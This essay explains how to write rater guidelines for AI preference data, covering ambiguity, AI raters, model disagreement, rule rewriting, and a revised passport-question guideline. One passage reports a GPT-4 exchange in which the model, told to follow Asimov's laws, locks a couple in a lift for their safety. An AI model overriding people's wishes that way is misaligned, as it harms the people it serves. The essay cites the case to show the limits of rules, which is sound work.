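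Even when raters are free to follow their own taste, the task should be clear. If the guideline asks, "Imagine you typed this request. Which response would you rather receive?", raters know to judge by their own taste. If it asked which response is "more helpful" instead, their answers would mix differences in taste with differences in how they interpreted the question.

To preserve the disagreement, the developer must collect several labels for each pair, store each rater's choice, and use a method that doesn't reduce the choices to a majority vote, such as training a separate reward model for each rater. The developer must still decide how the model responds to users. If 70% of people want a quick answer and 30% want a clarifying question first, the developer must either choose one behaviour for everyone or find out which each user prefers.

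### One AI rater, one reading

An AI rater reads the whole guideline every time and labels much more consistently than a crowd, but this consistency can hide ambiguity that the guideline still contains. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that when a rubric contains a contested term, the model has to choose one interpretation of it. If human raters split 60 to 40 on the passport question, the developer has a reason to look at the guideline. The developer loses that evidence if one model labels every such pair the same way.

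The design effect, which corrects for similarity among raters, shows how little the extra labels add. If a developer gives the same model the passport pair 1,000 times and it always applies the same reading, the correlation between its choices is 1 and the design effect is 1,000. Together, the labels provide as much information about how people could read the guideline as one rater's label would. If the model interprets "helpful" as answering the question as asked, the clarifying question loses all 1,000 times, so the labels are perfectly reliable but uniformly biased.

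How an AI rater interprets a guideline also depends on both the model and the text. *PReMISE* (2026) treats one AI rater with two different rubrics as two different evaluators, so a developer who edits the guideline should test the AI rater again. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that AI raters' verdicts could be predicted better than chance from the rubric's text alone, without the response they had judged. This may be because some criteria are easier to meet than others, and the paper doesn't claim that the wording caused the verdicts. Still, the result is a reason to try several wordings of a rule on the same response pairs.

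Asking people to check the AI rater's labels is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowd workers assign themes to quotations from community discussions. Those who saw labels suggested by a language model were no faster than the others, but they felt more confident and often accepted the suggestions, which changed the distribution of labels. The model also scored higher when it was graded against these labels. People who check an AI rater should therefore record their own choice before they see the model's.

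### Using several models to find gaps

A panel of different models can reveal some of the hidden ambiguity. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. Five open models judged whether responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. The models split on more than half of the conversations for 20 of the rules, and on more than 85% for two of those.

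One of the five most contested rules required a response to "minimize assumptions about the user not explicitly supported by the dialogue". A guideline for the passport question needs a very similar rule.

He and colleagues tried to reduce the disagreement by telling all five models how to interpret the rules. They adapted 12 strategies from American law, including reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. For the five most contested rules, the models usually disagreed less when they all had the same strategy than when they had none. But the choice of strategy could also change the verdicts, so a developer who imposes one for consistency is also making a decision about content.

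*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used disagreement among models to look for faults in model specifications, the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between two values and put them to 12 leading models. Where the answers diverged most, the models violated their specification 5 to 13 times as often. The researchers found principles that contradicted each other, wording open to several interpretations, and rules too coarse to separate a better response from a worse one.

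A developer can use the same idea before hiring any human raters. Several AI raters label a few hundred pairs under the draft guideline, and the guideline's writers read the pairs on which the raters disagree. This is quick and cheap, but it won't find a misreading that all the models share, or one that only people are likely to make.

### Letting a model rewrite the rules

He and colleagues also had a language model rewrite five contested rules. To measure ambiguity, they had one model judge each conversation 12 times, once under each legal strategy, and calculated the entropy of the verdicts:

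D = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the 12 readings that give a particular verdict, and the sum covers all the verdicts. D is 0 if all 12 agree, 0.41 if one differs, and 1 if they split evenly. The rewriting model generated new wordings, and the researchers selected those that lowered the average entropy. The rules below all begin with "Your response must".

| Original rule | Entropy | Rewritten rule | Entropy |
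|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty" and degrading treatment | 0.265 | "not promote or condone" the same things | 0.027 |
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | 0.413 | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.033 |

The rule on torture suggests how such large gains are possible. Most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with torture. A lasagne recipe, for example, clearly doesn't promote torture, but raters could disagree about whether it "opposes" torture. Interpretations probably converged because the new rule requires less. Most of the seven people who compared the selected rewrites with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues warn that their method doesn't guarantee that a rewritten rule still expresses its author's intent.

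*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested whether rules that AI raters find clearer also make them agree more with people. An editing model divided the rubrics for three data sets into 75 criteria. It then rewrote selected criteria using the items on which a panel of AI raters had disagreed and the reasons they had given, without seeing any human labels. Under the rewritten rubrics, the AI raters agreed with one another more often, but they did not agree more with people.

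One way to repair a guideline is to compare the labels it produces with correct ones and add rules to prevent the errors. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) had models mark the names of diseases and other medical terms in research abstracts. On one data set, GPT-5 scored 0.46 out of 1 with a minimal prompt and 0.73 when it also received the guideline written for human experts. The researchers then compared the model's labels with the correct ones on ten abstracts, had the model write a new rule for its most common error, and repeated the process until the score stopped rising. The new rules typically raised the score on 100 other abstracts by only 0.01 to 0.03, and some caused new errors, such as marking terms that were not diseases.

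Two rounds of the process with GPT-5 cost about $4 and took 28 minutes on one data set. A developer of preference data would have to use the authors' own labels as the target and hide some of them from the editing model to check the result.

### How much should a guideline specify?

People who write guidelines disagree about how much to leave to raters. Detailed rules make labels comparable across raters, teams and months, and people who disagree with a written rule can object to it specifically. But detailed rules also impose their writers' values on every label, and they fail on cases the writers did not foresee. For example, someone who writes "Prefer a clarifying question whenever the request is incomplete" is probably not thinking of a user who asks how long to boil an egg without saying how firm they want it.

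Lawmakers face the same trade-off. He et al. note that broad standards adapt to new circumstances better than precise rules do, but take more effort to interpret and enforce. Vague wording also helps lawmakers agree, because each can read a preferred meaning into it. "Helpful" may survive in rater guidelines for the same reason. Everyone on a product team can support the word without agreeing on what it means, which leaves raters to decide.

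Courts limit the damage from vague laws by following precedent, publishing their reasons and hearing appeals. A rater usually works alone and records only a choice, without reasons. He et al. therefore consider ambiguity especially risky in AI training, which lacks comparable checks on interpretation. Razeghi replies, in effect, that more rules can't remove the need for judgement, since someone must still decide which rule applies and which takes priority. Razeghi would rather make that judgement traceable, consistent and open to criticism.

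An exchange with GPT-4 that He and colleagues describe shows the limits of both broad principles and detailed rules. They told the model to operate a lift under the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. In the scenario, a couple wanted to go down to the lobby during a virus lockdown, so the model locked them in the lift for their safety. The broad principle led to a result few people would accept, but it's hard to imagine anyone writing a detailed set of rules that included one about lifts during lockdowns.

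The strongest argument for open rules is that developers have no special right to decide what "helpful" means. This is persuasive when the raters are the users themselves or represent the public, but much weaker when a company hires people to judge strangers' questions, because whoever takes the job then makes that decision. If the company switches to another supplier of raters, its standard may change without anyone choosing the new one.

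I expect such a company would do best with detailed rules for the few gaps that affect many pairs, a stated purpose for everything else, and a way to report cases the rules don't cover.

### A revised passport guideline

The guideline below follows that approach and again assumes that the company wants answers users can safely act on. Its full text should stay on screen while raters work.

A repaired guideline could ask raters which response is more likely to get the user to an answer they can safely act on, assuming only what the request says. Raters would return to this question whenever no specific rule fits. An error that could mislead the user would outweigh the other rules. Raters would reward a hedge that gives the user something to use, such as a range, a condition or a place to check, but count a hedge against a response if the answer is certain. If both answers are wrong, they would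 prefer the one that admits doubt. They would reward a clarifying question if the user's reply could change the answer and no short answer would cover the likely cases. Otherwise, they would prefer a direct answer, though they would not mark a question down just because the user has to reply. Raters would choose "Equal" if both responses are equally good. If the rules leave them unsure, they would choose "Not covered" and write down what is missing.

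Four examples go with it. Clarifying questions and hedges both win in some cases and lose in others.

| Request | Better response | Worse response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How long does it take to get a passport?" | "Which country, and is it a renewal?" | "Usually four to six weeks, longer in summer; check the current estimate." | The time depends on the country, and there are too many countries to list |
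| The same | "Usually four to six weeks, longer in summer; check the current estimate." | "Six weeks." | The hedge warns of delays and tells the user to check |
| "How long should I boil an egg?" | "Six minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one." | "Soft or hard?" | One line covers both cases |
| "What is the capital of Australia?" | "Canberra." | "I'm not certain, but it's probably Canberra." | The answer is certain |

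If the three raters from the passport example follow these rules, they will all rank the clarifying question first, the hedged answer second and "Six weeks" last. That order reflects a policy that getting the right figure is worth one more message. A company whose users mostly want a rough idea could change the first example and the rule on clarifying questions, and keep the rest.

No rater has tried the draft guideline, so it needs a pretest. The guideline also depends on raters knowing when an answer is certain or wrong, so the company should supply the relevant facts wherever it can.

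Even if raters understand every word of the rules, they still have to judge when a response should ask a question before answering. Suppose a user asks, "How much paint do I need for a bedroom?", and one response says "About five litres for two coats in an average room" while the other asks "How big is the room?" The user's reply could change the answer, but perhaps only by a litre or two. The rules don't specify how large a change justifies a question, and no single threshold would suit every subject. Raters have to weigh the harm a wrong answer could do against the nuisance of another message. Many will reasonably accept the estimate for paint, but if a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child, they should all prefer the response that asks for the child's age and weight.
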